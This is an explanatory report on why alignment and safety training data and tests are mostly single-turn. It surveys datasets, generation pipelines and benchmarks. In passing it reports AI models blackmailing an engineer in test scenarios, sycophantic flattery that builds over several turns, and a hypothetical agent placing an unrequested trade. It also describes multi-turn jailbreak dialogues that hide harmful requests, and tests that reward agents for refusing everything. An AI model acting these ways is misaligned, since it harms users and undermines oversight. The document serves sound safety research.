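# Why model-generated alignment data consists mostly of single-turn exchanges

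## What alignment data is and how models generate it

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. After this phase, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of responding to requests. Alignment data consists of the examples developers use after pretraining to teach the model intended behaviour, including safety and values.

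People used to write and label most of these examples, but language models now do much of this work. Anthropic reports that its Claude models write conversations, write replies that fit their intended values, and rank possible replies, all of which can be used to train later versions. One reason for the change is price. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human judgement about which of two replies is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent.

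Much of this data consists of single-turn exchanges, which contain one user message and one model reply. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the openly published training recipes as primarily single-turn. Yet people hold multi-turn conversations with the same models, with two or more rounds in which later messages can depend on earlier ones. They also use models as agents that act through tools over many steps.

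A trajectory is the full record of a conversation or an agent's task, including tool calls and their results. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, treat it as a chain of $T$ turns. At turn $t$, the model receives an input $q_t$ and gives a response $r_t$. A single-turn exchange is the case $T = 1$. When $T > 1$ and the conversation is live, the next input $q_{t+1}$ depends on $r_t$. For example, a user might reveal a new fact if the model asks a clarifying question, or make a bolder request if it flatters them. In a stored transcript, $q_{t+1}$ stays the same whatever the model would have replied.

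### Three ways to learn from an example

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. Each record is a list of messages labelled by role. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a library of training software, gives a simple example in which a user asks what colour the sky is and an assistant answers that it is blue. The model learns to predict the reply piece by piece, and the software ignores the user's words when it computes the error. The method doesn't require short data, and the same format can hold longer conversations. For longer conversations, *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes counting the error either on the final reply only or on every assistant reply. A developer can also turn a conversation of $N$ rounds into $N$ examples, each ending at a different reply.

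Preference training works from comparisons. A record, known as a preference pair, holds a prompt $x$, a better reply $y_w$ and a worse reply $y_l$. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, calls this the dominant format. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, and then push the main model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ directly. For any reply $y$, let $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far training has raised the probability of that reply. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

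$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The prompt $x$ appears only as a condition, after the bar, so the loss doesn't reward or penalize anything in it. "Better" is also relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both replies to a prompt can be wrong and the model can still learn from the comparison.

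In reinforcement learning, the stored record can be just the prompt, because the model writes its own replies during training. The replies are scored by a reward model, a program that checks the answer, or a judge model (a language model that scores, compares or filters model outputs). Group relative policy optimization, for instance, samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Developers call the prompt, scorer and surroundings together an environment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for harmlessness consisted of chat with a user and no tool calls. A longer task needs an environment that responds to the model, through either a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) or tools that return results.

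### One situation, three records

A user might want a model to endorse a bad financial decision, such as moving all their retirement savings into their employer's shares.

In a single-turn exchange, a user writes that they have $60,000 saved, are putting all of it into their employer's shares, and would like to hear that this is smart. Instead of praising the plan, the model should explain that they could lose both their job and their savings if the company has one bad year, and suggest a smaller stake. A grader can judge the reply using only the user's message and the reply itself.

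The same problem can develop gradually over five turns. The user first asks how a company share plan works, and the model explains. Next, the user mentions that their employer has had a great year, and the model agrees that the figures look strong. In the third turn, the user says that half their savings are already in the shares, and the model congratulates them on the gain without mentioning the risk. The user then asks for help writing a note to calm a worried spouse, and the model writes a warm one. In the fifth turn, the user says they will invest the other half tomorrow, remarks that the model has been on their side all along, and asks it to agree.

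If the model now gives the careful answer from the single-turn version, that reply is fine, but the conversation as a whole is arguably still flawed. The third reply omitted the warning, and the fourth helped to reassure the one person who was worried.

Agentic data consists of trajectories in which the model acts through tools over several steps. In one example, the model has access to a user's brokerage account and a vague instruction to make the retirement money work harder. It calls a tool to list the holdings and finds $60,000 in a broad index fund. It then requests recent returns and receives a table with the shares of the user's employer at the top. It places an order that sells the fund and buys those shares, gets a confirmation, and closes with a courteous message about growth. The harm is in the order, so someone who read only the opening request and the closing message would find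 little to object to. In a safe trajectory, the model would stop before placing the order and ask the user.

### What the label on a preference pair covers

The prompt field of a preference pair can hold a whole conversation. For the five-turn case, a developer would normally put the first four rounds and the fifth user message into $x$, and two candidate fifth replies into $y_w$ and $y_l$. The label ranks only those two replies. The round-three reply that omitted the warning is part of the prompt, so the loss does not penalize the omission.

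Training tools differ in how strictly they limit each comparison to a single reply. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide restricts each example to a one-turn conversation and requires the compared messages to be the last assistant message (the company is winding down this fine-tuning platform). Together AI requires each of the two outputs to contain exactly one assistant message. The function described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* is less strict. It treats the longest opening that the chosen and rejected versions share as the prompt, so two conversations could diverge in round three and the pair would compare everything after that point. A single label would then cover every reply after that point, without indicating which of them made the difference.

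Human labellers had a practical reason to judge only the last reply. Lambert notes that they normally give a preference only on the final prompt, and that when they judge every reply, the conversation continues from the one they chose. Because that conversation has to go on in real time, multi-turn collection is practical only if the same person writes the messages and judges the replies. Models that do both jobs don't have this scheduling problem, yet the format has mostly stayed. Song concludes that existing methods supervise local outputs and leave an agent's overall behaviour unconstrained, and lists objectives for whole trajectories as an open problem.

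### How a model writes the data

A typical pipeline starts with seed topics, then moves through prompt writing, a first reply, critique or rewriting, and finally judging and filtering. Kutasov and colleagues describe one in detail. They wanted a small set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude first reads Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the company's intended values for the model, and derives principles from it. It then invents types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type.

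The model then drafts the user's message and a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). It revises both because first drafts tend to sound generic, with users who introduce themselves by name and give far more context than a real person would. In one of the resulting chats, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defence to allow without human sign-off.

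Next, Claude writes a reply with an extra instruction that encourages answers in line with the constitution. Finally, a fresh instance of Claude reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply. To find out which steps mattered, the team removed some and measured how often the trained model took a harmful action, such as blackmailing an engineer, in test scenarios. The rate was 1% with the full pipeline, 2% without the prompt revision, which is within the margin of error, and 19% without the final rewrite.

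This kind of rewriting goes back to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Judging and filtering vary more between projects. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) divides the work among a generator, a judge and a response writer, and aims to produce harmless prompts that sound dangerous enough for a model to refuse them needlessly. *GR-SAP* (2026) discards generated questions that are trivial, garbled or off topic, then uses a guardrail model to find unsafe replies that need revision.

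Seed topics survive the move to longer conversations more or less unchanged. The other stages don't.

A single-turn pipeline can write all its prompts in advance. In a live conversation, the second user message has to respond to a reply that doesn't exist yet, so the pipeline has to simulate the user. Turn-by-turn simulation does this by alternating calls to a user simulator and an assistant. *TRACER* (2026), for example, first fine-tunes a simulator on real dialogues and then runs it with a fixed assistant until the simulated user is persuaded or drops out, or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Each additional round requires more calls and more text to process. One-pass generation instead has one model write both sides of the conversation in a single call.

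Graf and colleagues get around the problem another way, by generating extra user messages independently from an existing prompt and placing them before it. The original prompt stays last, so any preference pair attached to it can still be used. The method is inexpensive and was effective in their tests. But none of the generated messages responds to anything the assistant said, so the method could not produce the user in the example who reminds the model of its earlier support.

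Rewriting a reply in the middle of a conversation can leave the later messages inconsistent with it, a problem that single-turn data doesn't have. Suppose a critic adds the missing warning to the third reply in the share conversation. The user's next message, which asks for a note to calm the spouse, responded to a reply full of congratulations and may make no sense after the new one. The pipeline must either regenerate everything after the edit or rewrite only the last reply. The second option leaves earlier replies uncorrected, which is a drawback because Anthropic's pipeline relied mainly on the rewriting step.

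Judging a long conversation requires deciding whether to label the whole or a particular turn. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which trains a safety classifier for companion chatbots, compared labeling whole trajectories with labeling the first offending turn. With the same number of examples, labeling the first offending turn cut false positives from about 46% to 27%. Agentic data also requires extra stages. For each scenario, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) generates a user profile, a story, a series of tool calls and a final action, then applies judge models, fixed rules and a check for near-duplicates. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) audits what came before the point where the model is supposed to learn to stop, and discards cases in which the harm had already happened.

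### Four explanations and a rival

To explain why developers mostly use single-turn exchanges, Graf and colleagues point to the difficulty of simulating users and the expense of collecting real conversations at scale. They also observe that evaluation focuses on single turns. Cost is the most obvious explanation, and if it were the only one, single-turn exchanges should become less dominant as models get cheaper to run. But labelling would still be a problem even if generation were free, because a person or a model would have to decide which reply made a conversation go wrong.

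Another explanation is that the single-turn format was inherited. Early instruction tuning, which trained models to follow requests, paired an instruction with a response, and later datasets and software kept that format. If this is right, a team starting from scratch would produce longer exchanges. The last explanation is that single prompts make convenient tests. Developers collect data that improves their test scores, so difficult multi-turn tests should lead them to collect more multi-turn data. All four explanations can be true at once, and the disagreement is over how much each contributes.

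The rival view is that short data is often enough. Good judgement learned from single exchanges may transfer, meaning that the model also applies it in situations that differ from the training data, such as the fifth round of a conversation or the tenth tool call. Kutasov and colleagues found that about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice chats improved Claude's conduct in tests of autonomous tool use as much as a dataset 28 times larger that they had built to resemble those tests. Yet they also trace Claude 4's misconduct in such tests largely to safety data that was overwhelmingly ordinary chat without tools, which suggests that transfer depends on the quality and kind of short data.

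These causes can be sorted by what would remove them. A constraint is fundamental if it would remain even with cheap compute, better tools and full effort, and a habit if it would go once developers chose otherwise. OpenAI's one-turn rule looks like a habit, since the company could have written a different one. The dependence of each user message on the reply before it looks fundamental, although how much trouble it causes is a separate question. Other constraints fall in between because they shrink as models improve. For example, a user simulator that drops a bad idea after two polite refusals is no use for the conversation about the shares, but a stronger model may play the part well. Evidence about these constraints goes out of date quickly, so a 2023 finding about what models could not simulate or judge may no longer hold, even if it was accurate then.

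## What published datasets contain and where their format came from

Nobody has published a full count of alignment data by conversation length. Li and colleagues, whose updated survey includes work from as late as April 2026, report that early progress concentrated on single-turn settings, but they sort the field by task and don't count training examples. Companies also keep most of their post-training data private. The public evidence is therefore limited to one careful count of two large general datasets, and the sizes and average lengths that safety researchers list when they compare a new dataset with older ones.

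### Two general datasets with opposite structures

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) set out to label every sample in two open datasets for supervised fine-tuning. One is the training mix for Tulu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The other is SmolTalk, which a team at Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM2 models. The two datasets came out within months of each other, and each holds roughly a million samples.

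The labels came from Magpie, a framework in which a judge model tags each sample's task category, its difficulty and the clarity of its opening prompt, while other models score the reply and check for unsafe content. Djuhera and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge because a Qwen model, in a trial on 30,000 samples from each collection, rated far too many prompts "excellent". Magpie's labelling tool read only the first user message and the first reply, so Djuhera and colleagues rewrote the tool's prompts to include the whole conversation and added a label for whether a sample had one round or several. Labelling failed on fewer than 3% of samples.

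| | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Samples labelled | 911,782 | 1,024,791 |
| Multi-turn share, all tasks | 4.5% | 70% |
| Maths | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Coding | 4.3% | 46.4% |
| Advice seeking | 7.6% | 91.7% |
| Role play | 17.3% | 97.2% |
| Editing | 23.4% | 87.7% |

Graf and colleagues describe open recipes as primarily single-turn, which fits Tulu closely but doesn't fit SmolTalk at all. Within Tulu, the share of samples with a follow-up varies by task. Almost none of the maths problems have one, while nearly a quarter of the editing samples do, presumably because people ask for another draft. More than nine in ten requests for advice, the category that would cover the user with the employer's shares, are single exchanges.

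The 70% figure for SmolTalk is probably too high. Djuhera and colleagues counted messages, so a single exchange counts as two. They found that 39.8% of SmolTalk has six messages, or three full rounds, and another 28% has three. Complete rounds have an even number of messages, so a three-message record most likely holds a system prompt and one exchange. They attribute these records mainly to Magpie-Ultra, SmolTalk's largest component. But Magpie-Ultra makes up 39.8% of the collection, exactly the share with six messages, which leaves none of it to account for the three-message records. If the three-message records are single exchanges, about 42% of SmolTalk is multi-turn. That is still about nine times Tulu's share, and if the same mistake affected Tulu's figure, it could only have made that figure too high.

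SmolTalk contains conversations because its builders chose to generate them. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the team's base model, fine-tuned on existing public datasets, did worse than post-trained rivals of the same size, so the team made new data. For the conversational part, they used Magpie again, this time as a generator. Interconnects' *artifacts log 3 synthetic and math* describes the method as manipulating special tokens to get models to write their own prompts. A chat model has learned that a particular marker opens each user's turn. Given the marker and nothing after it, the model writes a plausible user message and then answers it. Adding the marker again after the reply produces a follow-up question.

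Each additional round takes another pass through the same loop, and the number of rounds is a setting. The original Magpie team used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make two-round conversations. SmolTalk's builders used the 405-billion-parameter version, added system prompts to steer the topics, and asked for three rounds. They generated a million conversations, used smaller models to remove weak, unsafe and near-duplicate ones, and put 431,000 into the final collection.

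They also had some evidence that extra rounds helped. They fine-tuned their base model on the single-turn and multi-turn versions of an earlier Magpie dataset. The model trained on the multi-turn version scored 5.40 on MT-Bench, a test made of two-round dialogues, while the one trained on the single-turn version scored 4.31. The multi-turn model also did better on school maths problems, scoring 20.6% against 14.6%.

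Tulu's builders filtered more than 23 million candidate prompts down to 939,344 samples, with an emphasis on reasoning, maths and code. To fill the gaps, they had GPT-4o write prompts from the point of view of invented personas. The subsets with "persona" in their names contain about 280,000 samples, or 31% of the labelled collection. They cover maths, algebra, code and precise instructions, which naturally take the form of one problem with one answer.

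Differences in subject matter explain little of the gap between the two datasets' multi-turn shares. If SmolTalk had Tulu's mix of tasks but kept its own multi-turn share within each task, about 61% of it would still count as multi-turn, by a rough reweighting of Djuhera and colleagues' figures. The caution about three-message records applies here too. Both teams had strong generators and similar numbers of samples, and one of them asked for follow-up questions. This is evidence against the view that cost or technical difficulty forces general post-training data to be single-turn.

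But SmolTalk shows only that simple conversations are easy to generate. In Magpie's method, the same model writes both sides, and nothing gives the user an aim that develops over several rounds. The method would readily produce three sensible questions about share plans, but it is much less likely to produce a user who spends four rounds collecting reassurance and then uses it to support a request.

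Neither team could have learned from standard benchmarks that it had chosen wrongly. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each collection and averaged its scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following. The model averaged 50.3% with Tulu, 51.4% with SmolTalk and 51.6% with a blend of 808,000 of the best-rated samples from both. These benchmarks consist of self-contained problems, so a team that uses them to choose its data has little reason to care how many rounds a sample has.

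### What the safety datasets contain

Neither collection is a safety dataset, and SmolTalk contains hardly any safety data. Djuhera and colleagues classify one of its components, Smol-Constraints, as safety data, but *SmolLM2* describes it as 36,000 instructions with detailed constraints on the answer, which is ordinary instruction following.

Tulu has a safety portion of 111,165 samples, 12.2% of the collection. The whole collection has only 40,963 multi-turn samples, so even if all of them were safety samples, 63% of the safety portion would be single exchanges. The real share is probably much higher, because Tulu also includes about 94,000 records of real users' chats, which are a likelier source of multi-turn samples.

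The figures for datasets built specifically for safety come from comparisons in other papers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, lists the average number of turns in the preference data that Meta collected or borrowed. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) give similar lists alongside their own datasets. Most of the newer datasets pair text with images.

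| Dataset | Size | How it was made | Turns per example | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless (2022) | 43,966 comparisons | People wrote the user's side, models the replies | 3.0 on average | *Llama 2* |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 333,963 records | Sampled from Anthropic's red-team dialogues | 1 | Yu and colleagues |
| RLHF-V (2024) | 5,730 | Human construction | 1 | Zhu and colleagues |
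| BeaverTails-V (2025) | 30,000 | Human construction | 1 | Zhu and colleagues |
| MMSafe-PO (2025) | 5,667 | Entity extraction | 1.97 on average | Zhu and colleagues |
| MTSA (2025) | 397 | Interacting models | 5 on average | Zhu and colleagues |
| MINT-Safe (2026) | 11,270 dialogues, 500 single refusals | Interacting models | 4 on average | Zhu and colleagues |

These few datasets are not a random sample, but among them the skew toward single-turn exchanges comes mostly from the number of records. Four of the seven rows average more than one turn, yet BeaverTails alone has more than five times as many records as those four combined. A developer who pools whatever is available will end up with mostly single-turn exchanges.

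*OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) describes a Chinese counterpart to SmolTalk, with about 70,000 samples after filtering, in which the number of rounds depends on the task. The team generated three rounds for the 11 task categories taken from Magpie-Ultra, five for everyday conversation, and one for safety questions, translation, summarization and rewriting. They had the same models and a working multi-turn pipeline throughout, so money and tooling can't explain much of the difference. They seem to have thought of safety as a kind of question answering, in which the model receives a dangerous question and responds to it.

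### Where the single exchange came from

The published datasets don't support the idea that alignment data shifted from conversations to single exchanges when models took over the writing from people.

Early safety data tended to be conversational. Anthropic's red-team collection has 38,961 dialogues in which people tried to provoke a chat model into harmful replies. ProsocialDialog (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write the objectionable remarks and crowdworkers to write constructive responses, over several rounds. Models wrote part of the text in both datasets, so they were producing multi-turn safety data before most developers had much of an alignment pipeline.

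Meta's own preference data was longer still, averaging 3.9 turns over 1.4 million comparisons that covered both safety and helpfulness. The company trained its safety reward model mostly on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus about 10% helpfulness data. So in 2023, a leading developer was teaching safety largely from multi-turn conversations labeled by humans.

The same table in *Llama 2* lists five datasets that average exactly one turn. They consist of summaries, answers from a web-browsing model, StackExchange posts, a Stanford collection of human preferences, and synthetic comparisons from the model GPT-J. Together they hold about 1.34 million comparisons, of which the synthetic set makes up 2.5%. Nearly all of this single-turn data came from settings where people had already divided the material into a request and a response, such as a forum question and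 its answers or an article and its summary.

Instruction tuning started from similar material. Early projects such as FLAN took existing language tasks, like translation or classifying the sentiment of a review, and rephrased them as instructions. For Self-Instruct (2022), Wang and colleagues wrote 175 example tasks and had GPT-3 generate thousands more in the same style. Each had an instruction, sometimes an input, and an output. A few months later, a Stanford group used the method with a stronger OpenAI model to make the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca. An Alpaca record has fields for an instruction, an input and an output, but none for a second user message.

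Alpaca was cheap and easy to copy, and many people did. Model generation thus added to the skew toward single-turn data by producing many more examples in a format that researchers had taken from older task collections. Some of the older material is still in use. For example, Tulu 3 includes almost 90,000 samples from FLAN's second version, about a tenth of its total.

Constitutional AI fits this history less closely because its data could include several rounds of context, although the method still supervised one reply at a time, as preference pairs generally do. Its red-team prompts came partly from Anthropic's human dialogues and partly from a model. In the 2022 paper, a prompt is a partial conversation, and the critique and revision steps work on the next reply.

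Multi-turn alternatives to Alpaca appeared almost immediately, and model-written conversations were available to download in 2023. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes several chat models from that year that were trained on multi-turn data from stronger models. The Vicuna team used only ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Baize and UltraLLaMA were trained on model-generated dialogues, and Zephyr's developers reused UltraLLaMA's dataset, UltraChat.

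Meta also used generated multi-turn data that year. Its early chat models tended to forget a standing instruction, such as to answer as a particular public figure, after a few rounds. To fix this, its researchers took existing dialogues, attached the instruction to every user message and sampled new replies from the model. They then deleted the instruction from every message except the first and trained on the result, ignoring the error on all earlier turns. Reusing existing dialogues meant they didn't need a user simulator. They made the data because they had seen a failure that can't occur in a single exchange.

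The two datasets that Zhu and colleagues list as human-made have one turn per example, and the two that came from interacting models have four and five. This is the reverse of the guess that model-generated data has fewer turns. People who write data by hand have good reason to keep it short, while two models can continue an exchange until the budget runs out.

### Conversations grown from single prompts

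The BeaverTails team sampled from Anthropic's red-team dialogues to make a single-turn question-answering dataset, according to Yu and colleagues. The dataset became a standard source of harmful prompts, sorted into 14 categories, and later teams drew on it to build conversations.

CoSafe is a set of three-round dialogues for testing models rather than training them. Yu and colleagues picked 100 prompts from each BeaverTails category and had GPT-4 expand each one into a dialogue that ends with the harmful question in less obvious wording. In their example, a model refuses a direct request for insults aimed at a person with schizophrenia. In the expanded version, the earlier rounds discuss the illness, and the last message asks for insults for "a person with this condition". When GPT-4's safety training interfered with the expansion, the researchers edited the prompt by hand. They also checked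 50 dialogues and found 3 in which the final question had changed in meaning or become weaker.

Expanding the single prompts into dialogues raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 14.5% to 39.4% but lowered Llama 3's from 34.9% to 11%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Llama 3 refusing more and partly to the extra context, which can make a bad request easier to recognize.

They also point out that the older dialogue datasets usually place the harmful question at the start. Turn counts can therefore be misleading, because a three-round conversation with all its difficulty in the first round teaches or tests roughly what a single exchange would.

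MINT-Safe, the training set from Zhu and colleagues, takes its seeds from three existing collections of images paired with harmful questions, including BeaverTails-V. The pipeline extracts a malicious goal from each seed and discards near-duplicates. A planner model then drafts a strategy with guidance for each turn. An attacker model writes the user's messages one at a time, using the plan and the conversation so far, and avoids openly harmful words. It can call an image generator when a new picture would help. A third model answers as the assistant.

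Several judge models then evaluate each dialogue, and the pipeline keeps only the ones they all approve. In a manual check of a tenth of the remaining data, people agreed with the judges 86% of the time. The dialogues are simulated turn by turn, so each user message can respond to what the assistant actually said, unlike in CoSafe.

Even here, training begins with single exchanges, 500 refusal examples that teach the model a stable way of declining before it sees any dialogue. Of these, 300 are harmful questions with refusals written by GPT-4o, each opening with an apology. The other 200 pair requests for medical or financial advice with a standard referral to a professional.

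Both projects save a great deal of work by starting from prompts that someone has already collected and sorted. As a result, each conversation is built around a single bad request, which the other rounds conceal or lead up to. This suits research on attackers but leaves out harms that have no single-prompt version. In the conversation about the employer's shares, for example, the user never makes a harmful request. The trouble lies in the model's own earlier replies, so nobody could have found that case by searching BeaverTails for seeds. A dataset can therefore have four or five turns per example and still cover only harms that a single prompt could express.

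### What the tools allow now

Software no longer does much to explain why supervised fine-tuning data is mostly single-turn, since current training libraries accept whole conversations as readily as single exchanges. Meta's reward models already took previous turns as input in 2023. Generation tools can also produce dialogues of different lengths. For its safety tests, *CompanionSafe* attempted 13,000 dialogues at each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven turns. The model playing the user tripped its provider's safety filter more often in longer dialogues, but this ended only 262 (2%) of the seven-turn attempts.

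Some fine-tuning services still allow only one reply per comparison in preference training. SmolTalk's builders fine-tuned on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, but then limited sequences to 1,024 tokens for direct preference optimization on the public dataset UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback had helped most consistently of the several public preference datasets they tried, and they report that the short data didn't harm the model's ability to handle long inputs.

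The old single-turn format also persists, less obviously, in filtering. Even in Djuhera and colleagues' version of the Magpie labelling tool, the input quality rating describes the user's opening message, and multi-turn samples score poorly on it. In Tulu, 26.5% of multi-turn samples are rated poor or very poor, against about 10% of single-turn samples. In SmolTalk, the figures are 11.5% and 1.7%.

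Many of these conversations are fine, as Djuhera and colleagues noticed, because the user clears up a vague opening in the next message and then gets a good answer. But a team that filters on the opening prompt will throw out multi-turn samples at several times the rate of single-turn ones, and may never notice because the remaining prompts all look excellent.

Scoring replies was the hard part of extending the tool to whole conversations. For a single exchange, Magpie scores the reply by comparing it with a reference model's reply to the same prompt. Djuhera and colleagues judged it infeasible to generate a comparable baseline for every full conversation in collections of this size, so they had the judge model score each multi-turn conversation as a whole from 0 to 5.

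## How safety tests favour single prompts

A single exchange is easier to score than a conversation, and that matters even more in testing than in filtering. A developer can send each prompt on a fixed list to a model, collect one reply and have a person, a program or a judge model score it. Every model gets the same input, so a difference in scores must come from the models or from chance. Anyone who doubts a result can run the list again. If the scoring method stays the same, this year's score can be compared with one from three years ago.

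Such lists are also quick to make. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of open safety datasets, describes one test of 40 prompts that its authors wrote. Another, HolisticBias, turns 26 sentence templates into about 460,000 test cases by filling in different descriptions of people.

A single message in which the user announces that they are putting $60,000 into their employer's shares would fit easily on such a list. The five-turn version would be harder to include because someone would first have to decide who writes the model's first four replies.

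### Two ways to test a conversation

A developer can script the whole history and ask the tested model only for the last reply. This keeps most of the advantages of a fixed list, but the earlier replies may not be ones the tested model would have given. In the conversation about the shares, the script would contain a reply congratulating the user and a warm note to the worried spouse, neither of which a more careful model would have written. The test would then measure how well that model recovers from another model's mistakes, which is useful but doesn't show whether it would have made them itself.

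A partial fix is to script only the user's side. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that edit files in a simulated office. Each of its 157 sequences starts from a fresh copy of the same workspace and sends a fixed series of messages, and the score depends on what the files contain afterwards. In the paper's worked example, the user eventually asks the agent to weaken a rule that requires human approval before a release. The next scripted message begins with "Good", so if the agent refused, the user praises it for something it didn't do. This matters little here, because the scoring happens before that message, but it would invalidate a test that depended on the later turns.

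The alternative is a user simulator, which can respond to whatever the tested model says, but the conversation then changes from run to run. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had Claude Opus 4.6 play the user in five-turn conversations about contested topics, and a judge model classified the last reply. When they ran 148 of these conversations twice with identical settings, the verdict matched in 117 cases, or 79%. When they tried eight different models as the user, pairs of them led to the same verdict about 73% of the time on average, and the verdict was the same with all eight in only 45% of cases.

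The judge was more consistent, giving the same verdict on the same transcripts 92% of the time after the researchers reworded its instructions. Most of the noise therefore came from the conversations. Some of it comes from the tested model, whose replies to a single prompt also vary between runs. But in a live conversation, a small difference in the first reply can change everything the user says afterwards.

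Nogueira and colleagues suggest allowing an error margin of about 20% on any one verdict and relying on averages over many topics. Repeating each conversation and taking the majority verdict would also help, but every repeat means running more conversations. Their design already needs 228 per tested model, with 1,140 replies from that model and as many messages from the simulator.

Simulated users also make it harder to compare results across years. When the tested model already leaned one way on a topic, Opus 4.6 as the simulated user persuaded it to take the opposite side in 71% of cases, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 59%. If a developer switches to a newer simulator, a worse score might therefore only mean that the simulated user has become more persuasive.

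### Open safety datasets up to 2024

Röttger and colleagues found 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 112 (78%) were intended only for evaluation, and just six consist of examples of good interactions made specifically for training. Chat-style prompts, such as open questions and instructions, appear in 88 of the datasets, while 24 use multiple-choice questions and nine use passages for the model to complete.

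Röttger and colleagues recorded 23 details about each dataset, but not the number of turns. Some of the 144 datasets, such as CoSafe and Anthropic's red-team dialogues, contain conversations. But an open question or an instruction is normally one message, so most of the 88 are probably lists of single prompts.

The six training datasets are consistent with the history of the format, although six is a tiny sample. The three that appeared before 2023, EmpatheticDialogues, SaFeRDialogues and ProsocialDialog, are all collections of dialogues. One of the three from 2024, SafetyInstructions, comes from a paper about models that follow instructions.

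Reusing prompts from older datasets helps to preserve the single-turn format, because a prompt copied from a single-turn list stays a single prompt unless someone builds a conversation around it, as CoSafe did. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Röttger and colleagues regard this increase as a sign that the field is maturing, which is fair, since sharing prompts saves effort.

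Developers were slow to adopt even the new single-prompt tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a public leaderboard in July 2024 and found that developers had reported safety results for 16 of the releases. The five open datasets developers used most all date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the 144 open datasets appeared in 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, test how a model continues a text, which better suits models that predate chat assistants. Developers probably keep using them because earlier scores are available for comparison.

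For 11 of the 16 releases, the developers also used their own undisclosed tests, so they may have tested conversations more than the public lists show.

Röttger and colleagues are more concerned with who the simulated users are than with how long they talk. They found a growing number of tests that simulate people deliberately trying to get past a model's safety training, but few that reflect ordinary use. They think this focus misses the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm. Most of these tests would leave out vulnerable users like the one with the retirement savings, even if the conversations were longer.

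### Testing moved to agents more than to long chats

That pattern no longer holds for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 agent safety tests published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only two appeared in 2023, and the number grew fastest in 2025.

Tests of ordinary conversation have seen less of this growth. Bisconti and colleagues sorted 34 prominent tests by design, including six that measure ability rather than safety. By a count of their table, 17 of the 18 agent tests involve several turns, compared with only two of the 16 tests without agents. One of those two is MT-Bench, the general two-round test that SmolTalk's builders used.

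The tests Bisconti and colleagues chose do not include CoSafe, so the real gap is a little smaller. They also count a series of tool calls as multi-turn even if the user speaks only once, so an agent test can be marked multi-turn without any back-and-forth between a person and a model. This newer kind of test would suit the agent that sells the index fund, but few tests would cover the five-turn chat about the same savings.

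Agent tests have kept many of the conveniences of single prompts. Of the 40 that Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed, 34 run in a simplified sandbox and 28 score the result with fixed rules, for example by checking whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Only five use isolated copies of real software or live systems. Twenty-four of the 40 don't measure whether the agent still does useful work, so an agent that refused every task could score well.

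Realistic tests take longer, which helps explain these choices. ToolEmu, an early test, uses a language model to invent the tools' responses. A case takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox, but human reviewers rejected 31% of the failures ToolEmu flagged. Less realistic tests may also make agents look safer than they are. Li, Fung and colleagues found that more realistic tests of similar risks tend to show higher rates of unsafe behaviour.

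They then ran 12 models through four of the tests to see whether the rankings agreed, and found no sign that they did. Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, with a $p$-value of 0.94. Some disagreement is expected because the tests cover different dangers, such as harmful requests from the user and malicious text in the agent's surroundings, but the four tests don't give developers a single number to improve.

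### What a first reply leaves out

This would matter little if a model's first reply predicted how it behaves later. Nogueira and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it does for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When asked about abortion or the death penalty, a model will often begin by explaining that it is an AI without personal opinions, and a single-turn test would record it as neutral.

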